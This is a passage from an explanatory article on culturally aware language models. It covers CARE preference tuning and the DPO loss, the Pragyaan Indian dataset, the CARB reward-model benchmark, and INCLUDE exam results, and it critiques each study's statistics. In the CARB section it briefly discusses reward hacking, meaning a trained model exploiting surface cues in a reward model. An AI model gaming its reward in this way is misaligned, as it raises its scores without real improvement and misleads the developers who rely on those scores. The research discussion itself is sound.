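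Part of the reason is that the answers differed so much in quality. On the Arabic test questions, Mistral 7B averaged 2.1 out of 10 and GPT-4o averaged 8.1, and people don't need much shared culture to agree on which of two such answers is better. The team also left out controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. Even the opinion questions require a balanced account. For example, a good answer on stinky tofu explains why some Chinese people like it and many don't.

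A handful of raters can miss much of the variation in what people prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* drew on representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 models. Two raters are enough to establish that the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", but not which reply to a grieving colleague Arabs in general would prefer.

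### From ratings to a training signal

For each training question, the team paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and tuned the models on these pairs, mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model directly on the pairs, so developers don't need to train a reward model first.

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss smaller. For one pair, the DPO loss is:

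loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the question, y_w is the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser).
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy from before the tuning.
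- β is a positive number. The larger it is, the less the model has to depart from the reference to bring the loss down.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the formula from the older method, which uses a reward model. In that method, a reward r(x, y) scores each answer, and the developer looks for the model that gets the highest reward without moving too far from the reference model. The best such model is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

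The usual assumption is that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both answers are to the same question, so the Z(x) term cancels in the subtraction. The resulting probability depends only on the two models, and the loss is its negative logarithm.

Suppose the preferred answer about the red envelope explains that four sounds like "death", and the rejected one is that money is money. The probabilities below are invented, and real probabilities for whole answers are much smaller, but only the ratios matter.

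| Answer | Before tuning | After some tuning | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.000002 | 0.000008 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Rejected | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Before tuning, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some tuning, the difference between the logarithms is 2.08. With β at 0.3, the loss is −log σ(0.62) = −log 0.65, or 0.43.

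The rejected answer is still over 37 times as likely as the preferred one, because the loss measures only change from the reference. Training could also have reached 0.43 by making the rejected answer one-eighth as likely and leaving the preferred one unchanged. The model would then have learned to avoid one bad answer without becoming more likely to mention that four is unlucky.

### Results by category

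The team tuned the four small models separately for each language. GPT-4o then compared their answers to the test questions with reference answers and scored them from 1 to 10. These are the scores before and after tuning:

| Culture | Model | Entities | Opinion | Norms | Commonsense | Literacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Gemma 2 9B | 4.89 → 5.50 | 8.46 → 8.53 | 7.55 → 7.90 | 6.67 → 7.26 | 4.72 → 5.17 | 6.49 → 6.89 |
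| | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.14 → 3.86 | 4.16 → 5.90 | 4.62 → 5.36 | 3.93 → 5.56 | 3.03 → 3.69 | 3.78 → 4.88 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 6.89 → 7.20 | 7.86 → 8.76 | 7.48 → 7.66 | 6.80 → 6.90 | 7.37 → 7.53 | 7.28 → 7.61 |
| | Mistral 7B | 3.03 → 2.43 | 3.83 → 3.90 | 3.93 → 4.53 | 4.38 → 5.00 | 2.43 → 2.20 | 3.53 → 3.61 |
| Arab | Gemma 2 9B | 4.73 → 5.30 | 6.56 → 6.82 | 6.33 → 6.93 | 5.60 → 6.55 | 3.28 → 3.57 | 5.33 → 5.84 |
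| | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.08 → 4.33 | 3.62 → 4.43 | 2.87 → 3.70 | 3.07 → 4.50 | 2.07 → 2.36 | 3.30 → 3.86 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.65 → 4.55 | 5.84 → 6.40 | 5.44 → 5.55 | 4.88 → 5.33 | 2.84 → 3.35 | 4.61 → 5.06 |
| | Mistral 7B | 2.56 → 2.60 | 2.46 → 3.36 | 2.03 → 2.46 | 2.13 → 2.10 | 1.34 → 1.40 | 2.11 → 2.38 |
| Japanese | Gemma 2 9B | 4.46 → 4.40 | 6.50 → 6.60 | 5.67 → 5.80 | 6.50 → 6.67 | 2.33 → 2.93 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
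| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.20 → 3.20 | 3.93 → 4.67 | 2.47 → 2.80 | 2.57 → 3.20 | 1.97 → 1.67 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.13 → 2.77 | 5.67 → 5.73 | 4.13 → 4.30 | 4.60 → 5.17 | 2.37 → 1.90 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| | Mistral 7B | 1.70 → 1.83 | 3.96 → 3.90 | 2.40 → 2.43 | 2.48 → 2.33 | 1.20 → 1.23 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, although Mistral's in Japanese rose by only 0.01. Single cells are less reliable because each is based on 30 questions, and one answer that goes from the worst score to the best raises the cell's value by 0.3.

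Averaged over the twelve rows, commonsense rose by 0.58, opinion by 0.51 and norms by 0.38, compared with 0.29 for entities and 0.17 for literacy. Norms improved in every row, while entities and literacy each got worse in three. Preference tuning seems to have helped least with questions that depend most on knowing a specific fact.

GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' scores, so it was a fairly good judge. But its own answers were among the nine that the raters compared, and the raters probably preferred many of them. As in the Kazakh study, the tuned models may have learned to write more like their judge.

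Two outside tests without this problem, short-answer questions from the BLEnD benchmark and multiple-choice questions from the Include benchmark, gave mostly similar results. All the Chinese scores on both tests rose, by 0.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and Japanese scores on Include rose slightly. But tuning did not help overall on the Arabic part of Include, where one score fell by 6.1 points.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published *CARE* scores for a 2026 model.

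### Cultural content or just better data?

To test whether the cultural content mattered, the team also tuned the models on UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, two general preference sets translated from English that reward truthful and helpful answers. Training on *CARE* gave the higher average score in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was Llama in Arabic, which scored 3.88 with UltraFeedback and 3.87 with *CARE*.

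Mistral in Chinese is nearly another exception. DPO raised its score only a little, and tuning it on the same cultural data with two other methods, KTO and SimPO, left it slightly below its untuned score.

The team describes the general sets as 3 to 17 times larger than *CARE*. This is true for Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese sets have only about 1,700 and 2,000 pairs, compared with 1,513 in *CARE*.

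The size of the advantage varied a lot. UltraFeedback, which involved no cultural selection, produced about four fifths of Qwen's improvement in Chinese and of Gemma's in Arabic on its own, but in Japanese, OpenOrca lowered the scores of all four models. Because the general sets are translations, the comparison can't separate the benefit of cultural content from that of natural-sounding text. A general preference set by native speakers would have been a better control.

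The experiment on mixing cultures suggests that general practice in the language matters too. The team tuned Llama on the same number of pairs each time, either all about the local culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. All the questions were in Chinese or Arabic.

| Training pairs | Score on Chinese culture | Score on Arab culture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 3.30 |
| Foreign cultures only | 4.69 | 2.98 |
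| Local culture only | 4.87 | 3.51 |
| Half and half | 4.94 | 3.54 |

Mixing foreign and local pairs raised the score by only 0.07 in Chinese and 0.03 in Arabic compared with local pairs alone, though the team concludes that mixing helps. Over 150 questions, a model gains about 0.07 if the score for a single answer rises from 1 to 10. The paper's summary illustrates the benefit of mixing with a rise from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese, but that is the difference between foreign and local pairs.

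The 4.69 is more surprising, because pairs about other countries gave Llama more than four fifths of the improvement on Chinese culture that Chinese pairs did. Most of what it learned must therefore have been something other than facts about China, perhaps how to give a direct and specific answer in Chinese. In Arabic, foreign pairs made the model worse, so the subject of the questions did matter there.

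Instruction tuning, which trained the models to imitate the reference answers, did much worse than preference tuning on the same cultural material. Seven of the twelve averages fell, and Qwen's Chinese score dropped from 7.29 to 5.40. The models' developers had already tuned them extensively, and imitating a small set of new answers may have undone some of that tuning.

### Why weak models gained little

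*CARE* concludes that preference tuning strengthens models that already know something about a culture and does little for those that don't. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, started at 2.43 on Chinese literacy and 3.03 on Chinese entities, and both scores fell after tuning.

A low starting score can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 also started low but gained more than any other model in all three languages. The gain probably depends on how much a model has learned but doesn't use in its answers. Before tuning, Llama's answer about the red envelope was that money is hard currency and the amount is not necessarily a problem. After tuning, its answer was that four sounds like "death". That fact very likely appeared many times in Llama's pretraining data, and tuning made the model more likely to include such facts in answers about customs.

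If the proverb about hot bread never appeared in pretraining, the pair about it may teach a model what that proverb means, but not what any other proverb means. DPO can still reduce the loss on such pairs by making the bad answers less likely, but the model then replaces one wrong guess with another.

Pretraining can supply the missing knowledge. The team also looked at Swallow, a family of models made by continuing to pretrain existing models on Japanese text. The extra pretraining raised scores on Japanese culture far more than preference tuning did. The largest gain from preference tuning in Japanese was 0.66 points, for Llama tuned with MAPO instead of DPO. The Tajik results supported the same conclusion.

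For a country with little data, a few hundred rated pairs are a cheap way to get better answers from a model already trained on a lot of text about the country, but they are a poor substitute for that training.

### What residents know and what the web contains

The team also checked where this knowledge can be found. It asked native speakers which questions they could answer confidently without looking anything up. It then entered each question into Google, extracted the main text of the top ten pages, had GPT-4o score each page's text as if it were a model's answer, and kept the best score. The table compares the results with those of two large models from 2024.

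| Culture | Source | Entities | Opinion | Norms | Commonsense | Literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Known to native speakers | 50% | 53% | 96% | 100% | 56% |
| | Web search | 5.63 | 4.53 | 2.69 | 2.90 | 6.53 |
| | GPT-4o | 8.39 | 9.43 | 8.72 | 9.00 | 8.06 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 8.96 | 9.30 | 9.03 | 9.23 | 9.30 |
| Arab | Known to native speakers | 70% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| | Web search | 5.87 | 3.11 | 2.31 | 2.96 | 7.19 |
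| | GPT-4o | 7.51 | 8.66 | 8.80 | 7.83 | 7.37 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 7.90 | 8.16 | 8.70 | 8.00 | 7.39 |
| Japanese | Known to native speakers | 17% | 87% | 87% | 93% | 23% |
| | Web search | 3.43 | 2.77 | 2.63 | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| | GPT-4o | 8.37 | 8.37 | 7.73 | 8.60 | 8.30 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 7.67 | 8.87 | 8.90 | 9.07 | 7.77 |

Native speakers knew nearly all the norms and everyday facts but far fewer of the entities and literary items. The 17% for Japanese entities would be 5 of the 30 test questions. These figures are based on what the annotators reported about themselves. If the annotators included the people who wrote the questions on norms, the scores there are high partly because those people already knew the answers.

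Even so, this affects how to read the averages in the tuning results, which give equal weight to norms that every resident needs and entities that most residents couldn't identify either. A model that scores poorly on Japanese entities may be less useful for a school essay, but people in Japan don't expect one another to know those entities.

Web search shows roughly the opposite pattern, scoring lowest on norms in all three cultures. This is some of the best evidence that people rarely write down what everyone around them knows. Searches in the local language found better text than English searches for entities, opinions and literacy, but for norms and commonsense this advantage often shrank or reversed. One possible reason is that foreigners ask in English about things like whether a Chinese film starts on time, and other foreigners answer them.

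However, many of the questions on norms grew out of posts about culture shock, some of them on largely English-speaking sites like Reddit, so an English search would naturally do well on those. Low search scores also don't always mean the information is missing, since a page can describe a custom without answering the question directly.

The large models' scores support this reading. GPT-4o scored 8.80 on Arab norms, while the best web pages averaged 2.31. It presumably learned the customs from stories, forum threads and passing remarks that no search would return as an answer. Retrieval is therefore unlikely to help much with norms. It looks more promising for Arab sayings, where web search scored 7.19, compared with 3.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.80 for Mistral Large.

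DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had the highest average on Chinese culture, at 9.16 against 8.73 for GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4o on Japanese culture, by 8.45 to 8.27, so its lead on Chinese culture can't be due only to more Chinese training data. GPT-4o also graded its own answers, which makes such small differences hard to trust.

### A larger dataset for Indian languages

A later project, *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025), had many more examples but a less convincing result. It presents 22,500 instruction-tuning examples and 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. Its researchers work at Krutrim AI, an Indian company that builds its own models.

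The process begins with requests in English. Some come with answers from 57 existing datasets. For others, a language model expands a small set of requests into a larger one and then answers them. A model translates everything into an Indian language, and a team of 50 annotators corrects the results and adds Indian references where they fit. The corrections were necessary because grammar in a sample of the raw translations scored only about 3.6 out of 5 even in Hindi, Telugu and Punjabi, where it was best.

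Rachamalla and colleagues label each example with one of three levels of Indian context. At the first level, a request for breakfast ideas gets pancakes, cereal, toast and scrambled eggs. At the second, the same request gets idli, dosa, paratha and poha, all common breakfasts in India. At the third, the request itself mentions India.

The second level addresses the problem that Mor-Lan and colleagues measured, in which models assume an American setting unless told otherwise. But it accounts for only 10% of the instruction-tuning examples, compared with 58% for the third level and 32% for the first. The paper describes first-level answers as culturally neutral, but the pancakes in the breakfast example don't seem neutral. Many first-level examples are probably on subjects like grammar or arithmetic, where no Indian answer exists. Any that resemble the breakfast example would teach a model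 to assume an American setting, which the dataset is meant to correct.

To test the preference examples, the team used DPO to tune two models from 2024 and 2025, Llama 3 8B and the company's own Krutrim-2 12B. A model judge then scored answers from before and after tuning against reference answers. The main result is that the tuned Krutrim model won or drew 60.4% of the comparisons and lost 29.9%, which sounds like a lead of two to one. The appendix gives the full breakdown:

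| Model | Tuned version wins | Untuned version wins | Draw | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2 12B | 31.7% | 29.9% | 28.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 11.0% |

Adding the draws to the wins overstates the tuned model's advantage, because a draw counts equally for the untuned Krutrim model, which won or drew 58.5% of the time. The difference between the two models is 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

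Llama's lead of 8.9 points is larger. The main text gives its wins and draws as 61.1%, but they add up to 62.9%. The lower figure is the sum of its wins and losses, so somebody probably added the wrong columns. The paper describes the test as around 100 examples from nine categories. If that means 100 in total, the lead could be due to chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if it means 100 per category.

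Neither result is strong evidence of how well the models know Indian culture. The test questions come from Updesh, a Microsoft dataset that covers similar categories to the training data, including general language tasks as well as cultural ones. The paper doesn't report separate results for questions about India, so the models may have learned more about local customs from the extra 100,000 examples than the totals suggest, or nothing at all.

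## Ten cultures: testing the models that score answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, though the *CARE* team mainly used DPO, which doesn't need one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models score answers about ten cultures.

### How a reward model passes on its errors

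A reward model with poor cultural judgment affects every answer it scores, in every model that developers train with it, whereas a careless rater affects only the pairs they rated.

A small error in a reward model's scores can have a large effect on the tuned model. In the standard method, tuning multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and β is the same positive number as in DPO. Suppose a model is three times as likely to advise against tipping in China (the correct answer) as to recommend it. If the reward model wrongly scores the recommendation 1 point higher and β is 0.5, full tuning multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e², or about 7.4, making it about 2.5 times as likely as the right one. *Jury Duty* (2026) adds that such a bias is hard to notice because it appears only as a score.

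The bias can come from the model developers start with as well as from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom".

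### Numbers and written judgments

Some reward models output a single number for each answer. Developers usually train them with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The derivation of DPO starts from the same formula. For answers A and B with scores r_A and r_B, it is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

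If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is σ(1.5), or 82%. Training widens the gap between the scores if the rater did prefer A and narrows it otherwise. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 82%, because the probability depends only on the difference, so this training doesn't give a score of 2.0 any fixed meaning by itself.

Other reward models are model judges, which write out a comparison of the answers and pick the best one. This is slower, but developers can read the reasons and tell the judge what to look for.

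### How CARB was built

The benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 questions in four domains:

| Domain | Questions | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2,080 | An Australian website about cultures and a collection of statements about customs | Whether people tip in China |
| Values | 2,496 | The World Values Survey | How far a Japanese person would agree that technology makes life healthier and easier |
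| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of toxic text | An abusive Spanish post about a hacker's arrest |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms and proverbs | Which Russian proverb fits an English paraphrase |

The ten "cultures" are ten languages. English covers the United States and Britain, Spanish covers Spain and Mexico, and Arabic covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

Each question has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The team produced good answers by giving strong models the matching reference text, and bad ones by giving three models a text about another culture, such as American customs for a question about China. Software then checked that good answers resembled the correct reference and bad ones did not. The models seem to have answered the safety and language questions without being given such texts.

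The good answer on tipping is that Chinese people find it demeaning, because it is something a superior does to an inferior. This is an almost word-for-word translation of the website, an Australian guide for outsiders. A reward model that scores this answer higher matches the guide, but may or may not match what people in China think.

GPT-4o translated the survey questions from English, although people in Japan had answered them in Japanese. Three students corrected the questions using web searches and machine translation. Students also checked a sample of the answers against the source texts, reading translations where necessary. The main text reports their agreement as above 80%, but the appendix gives 81.1% for the bad answers and 72.5% for the good ones.

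In a later check of the full set, GPT-4o's judgments matched 84.8% of the labels on bad answers but only 65.1% of those on good ones. If its judgments are right, about a third of the answers labelled good are doubtful, and a model that rejects one of them isn't necessarily wrong. But GPT-4o isn't an independent check, because it also wrote many of the questions.

### Results by domain and language

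The table shows some of the leading models, in percent correct:

| Model | Output | German | Chinese | Arabic | English | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Judgment | 83.4 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Judgment | 85.3 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Judgment | 84.5 | 80.7 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (2024) | Number | 78.1 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
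| GPT-4o (2024) | Judgment | 80.9 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | Number | 75.3 | 71.9 | 66.9 | 77.5 | 71.0 |

Models that write judgments took seven of the top ten places. The comparison slightly favours them because they were instructed to consider cultural awareness, while the models that output numbers ran with their default settings. Qwen3-235B was also among the models that wrote or translated CARB's answers, so it may score answers in its own style higher.

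The reward models did best on safety, with most scores around 80%, but those scores may have little to do with culture. For the Spanish post, a reward model could choose the good answer without any information about Spain. That answer is a long lecture from Llama 3.3 on respectful language. The bad answers come from models that people had modified to refuse less, and they include a call to join in the hacking.

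Values was the weakest domain. In the Japanese example, the survey result was 8 out of 10, so the good answer agrees with the statement and the bad ones rate it about 1. The bad answers are still plausible as individual views, since many Japanese people may distrust technology. As with KorNAT, the question tests whether a model can predict the typical answer.

The models that write judgments generally did better on commonsense and language. They did not do better on English idiom and politeness, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to finer differences between the answers. In their example, a worker declines an after-work invitation. The good answer ends with "I'd love to join another time", while a bad one ends with "maybe I can join next time", which doesn't seem clearly worse.

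The team also concludes that models do better in languages with more training data. But Qwen3-235B scored 79.8% in Thai and 71.5% in English. Its three lowest scores were in English, Spanish and Arabic, the languages that cover several countries. Values questions make up 39% of the test in these languages and 24% in the others. If a model correctly answered half of the values questions and 85% of the rest, this difference alone would lower its score in these languages by about 5 points.

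There appear to be no published CARB scores for models from 2026. *JuICE* (2026) gives newer judges a much harder task, marking the faulty passages in a text rather than choosing the best of four ready-made answers. It uses 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors, checked by native speakers, that models made in ordinary writing for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For example, one text described jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where it suggests funerals. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.50.

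### Whether a better score leads to better models

CARB is useful to developers if reward models that score well on it also produce better models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by tuning the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models. They then measured the tuned models' cultural performance on BLEnD and OMGEval, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-4o as judge.

They report an r² above 0.6 between CARB scores and the results, meaning that a straight line through the points accounts for over 60% of the variation. For M-RewardBench, a general reward-model test translated from English, r² was below 0.1.

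The second figure depends on one doubtful entry. The full results list a reward model called ArmoRM twice, with different scores. In the second listing, its M-RewardBench score is 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without that entry, r² for M-RewardBench rises from 0.02 to 0.35 on BLEnD and from 0.04 to 0.23 on OMGEval, while CARB's stays at about 0.66 on both.

In another experiment, 20 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to every question on three tests, for each of four language models. The team compared the reward models' rankings in this experiment with their rankings on CARB and M-RewardBench, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for M-RewardBench.

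Another problem with the published data is that the two tables report different outcomes. They should match, because the answers don't depend on which benchmark the team compares them with. The answers that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked from Gemma 2 9B's rank second of 20 on BLEnD in one table and twelfth in the other. Using the outcomes in the CARB table for both benchmarks raises the average for M-RewardBench to 0.49.

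CARB still predicts cultural performance better than the general benchmark, but that benchmark is more informative than the paper suggests. The outcome tests mostly cover knowledge, so they offer little support for CARB's questions about values and safety.

### Language and country names as cues

A reward model can score the right answer highest because of features that don't make it right. To test for this, the team took 100 commonsense questions in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the good answers in four ways. One original answer explained that Chinese people value collectivism and family ties.

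- **Changed content:** the answer now claimed that Chinese people value individualism and personal space.
- **No country label:** "Chinese people" became "people".
- **Another language:** the answer appeared in Spanish, although the question was in Chinese.
- **Rephrasing:** the wording changed but the meaning did not.

A reward model's score should fall most when an answer's content becomes wrong. This happened with three of the ten models tested, all among the stronger ones. The other seven reacted more to surface features.

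The team acknowledges that not all of these reactions are mistakes. An answer about "people" is less clear when the question is about China, and most people who ask in Chinese don't want a reply in Spanish. Rephrasing is the fairest control, and it had the least effect. The team also measured how likely the judgment-writing models were to produce each answer, instead of asking them for a verdict. A model that nearly always replies in the user's language will assign a low probability to a Spanish reply to a Chinese question, regardless of how it would judge the content.

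A later study, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), avoids the language mismatch by using professional translations of both questions and answers in 23 languages. Eight reward models and judges gave the same content different scores depending on the language, and languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English was near the bottom.

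One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, scored the better answer higher in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every answer above a fixed score, they accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Bradley-Terry training allows this gap because it compares answers to the same question and doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. CARB can't detect the problem because the four answers it compares are normally in the same language.

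A model in training can learn to exploit such cues, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues believe they saw this when they used Qwen2.5 7B as the reward model. But reward hacking normally raises the reward while real performance gets worse. Here both fell after about 100 steps and the model's output became more random, so unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation.

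### Training with written criteria

The team developed Think-as-Locals to make judges rely less on surface features. The judge writes weighted criteria for a good answer, then uses them to choose between two answers. In training, it writes eight judgments for each pair. A correct choice scores +1 and a wrong one −1, with an additional reward if the written reasoning made the correct choice more likely. Training then favours the judgments that scored above the average of the eight.

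These are the results in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, in percent correct:

| Model | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |

All three models scored higher than Qwen3-235B, which got 76.0% on this part of CARB without the same training. But 15,459 of the roughly 34,700 training pairs were left over from building CARB, and another 11,865 came from *CARE*. The models were therefore trained on questions and answers made in the same way as the test.

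The paper's comparison with RM-R1, an existing way of training judges to reason, suggests that the data mattered more than the method. RM-R1 reached 75.5% with the same 7B model and comparable training data. Think-as-Locals scored 3.3 points higher, a difference equal to about a fifth of its total gain. Models from other families gained less than the 7B model, with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B improving by between 6.5 and 8.7 points.

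After training, the judge's scores responded more to changes in content and less to surface changes, especially when it wrote out criteria. In a published example, the untrained model preferred an answer that Chinese guests customarily arrive a little late, while the trained model chose the answer that they are punctual. The trained model's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%). These would suit almost any factual question, so the model had probably learned the fact about punctuality, or learned to look for it, rather than learned to think like a local. More specific criteria may help more. In *JuICE*, judges detected subtle errors more often when they had a list of cultural error types with examples.

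Even with better criteria, developers must decide whose judgment a reward model should follow. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people in 12 countries to judge AI behaviour, such as whether an AI endorses a user's delusion by helping with a practical task that stems from it. The majority gave the same answer in every country on only one of 11 such questions, though with five people per country, some of the differences are probably due to chance. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train reward models to represent the preferences of different communities. Across seven countries, this improved the reward models for minority preferences by up to 7 points.

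## Local examinations, translated tests and the language of the question

Countries test local knowledge in school exams, professional licensing tests and driving tests. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 multiple-choice questions from such exams in 52 countries. The questions cover 44 languages, and each is in the language of the original exam. Like the questions in South Korea's textbook test, they were written natively, but they were written to test people rather than models.

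### Questions from real exams

About 60% of the questions had not appeared in an earlier benchmark. The rest came from existing collections of exam questions in languages such as Arabic, Chinese, Turkish and Persian. Native speakers and regional associations helped the team find exams for the new questions, and software extracted the questions from PDFs and web forms. Native speakers on the team then checked the extracted questions against the originals, corrected errors and removed questions that depended on a picture or a table.

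An official answer key is more authoritative than one written by a language model, such as the British benchmark's, but it goes out of date in the same way.

The team sorted the questions into four groups:

| Label | Share of questions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 34.4% | Subjects with the same answers everywhere, such as mathematics and physics |
| Explicitly regional | 18.8% | Laws, regulations, procedures, clinical guidelines and licensing rules |
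| Cultural | 16.4% | A region's history, language and social norms |
| Implicitly regional | 30.4% | Other subjects in which the place may affect the answer, such as business practice |

Labelling every question separately would have cost too much, so the team labelled whole exams. In a medical licensing exam, a question about how the kidneys work therefore gets the same label as one about national prescription rules.

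*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to label each question in INCLUDE's standard samples for Lithuanian and Estonian. The model classified 69% of the Lithuanian questions but only 17% of the Estonian ones as culturally sensitive, meaning that they involve knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The samples were supposed to come mostly from regional subjects.

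The true Estonian share may be even lower. When three native speakers labelled 100 Estonian exam questions, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority on 90 and had labelled the other ten sensitive when the majority had not. INCLUDE's Estonian score therefore mostly measures general school knowledge in Estonian.

### Scores by language and subject

Running GPT-4o on all the questions cost more than $1,000, so most results use a sample of 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models Romanou and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or 2024. GPT-4o got 77.3% right, or 79.0% when it reasoned step by step. Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.6%, Qwen2.5 14B 61.4% and Gemma 7B 54.5%.

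Scores have risen a lot since then. A reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two 2026 models with the same underlying weights, gives 90.5% on INCLUDE. That is an average over 44 languages, so a few could still score much lower. If every language counted equally and 40 of them averaged 93%, the other four would average about 65%.

The 2024 results show how uneven such an average can be. Romanou and colleagues examined three open models whose developers had published a list of training languages, and found that the models did best in those languages. In unlisted languages that used a familiar script, Aya Expanse 32B scored 44.1% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 51.7%. When the script was also unfamiliar, the models often scored worse than random guessing.

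The models that scored worse than random guessing had probably failed to answer in the expected format. Even GPT-4o had some trouble with this, because in certain languages it explained the background first and reached the 50-token limit before choosing an option. Raising the limit to 512 tokens improved its average score by 3.1%, but its Uzbek score by 17.2% and its Armenian score by 13.1%. A tester who kept the short limit to save money would have greatly underestimated what GPT-4o knew about Uzbekistan.

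Among the three regional labels, GPT-4o did worst on cultural questions and second worst on explicitly regional ones. Universal questions were also among the hardest, because many of them are on mathematics and chemistry. Since a question's label depends on its subject, differences in scores between labels partly reflect differences in subject and cannot be attributed to a lack of local knowledge alone.

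Scores on professional exams were particularly weak, averaging 68.6%. In Persian, GPT-4o scored 43.2% on certification exams but more than 66% on geography and on sociology. In Greek, it scored 54.1% on medical licensing questions and 71.3% overall. These exams test reasoning as well as knowledge of national rules. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o most on professional and scientific subjects and least on the humanities and licence exams such as driving tests. This pattern is consistent with failures in the latter group coming from missing facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning for longer.

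History allows a fairer comparison, because many countries examine their own history and world history separately. Romanou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results on 11,148 history questions. The model did better on world history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu.

A model's poor grasp of Armenian can't explain why it does worse on Armenian history than on world history, since both exams are in Armenian. A gap in the training data is a more likely explanation, because people write about world history in many languages and about Armenian history in few. But exams on a country's own past may also go into more detail, and the study didn't match the two kinds of exam for difficulty.

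Telling the models which region a question came from generally didn't help, probably because the language already indicated the region. Giving the instructions in English raised scores by only around 1.5% on average, mainly by reducing formatting errors. The questions themselves stayed in the original language, so the experiment doesn't show whether a resident would do better to ask in English.

### What translation does to a test

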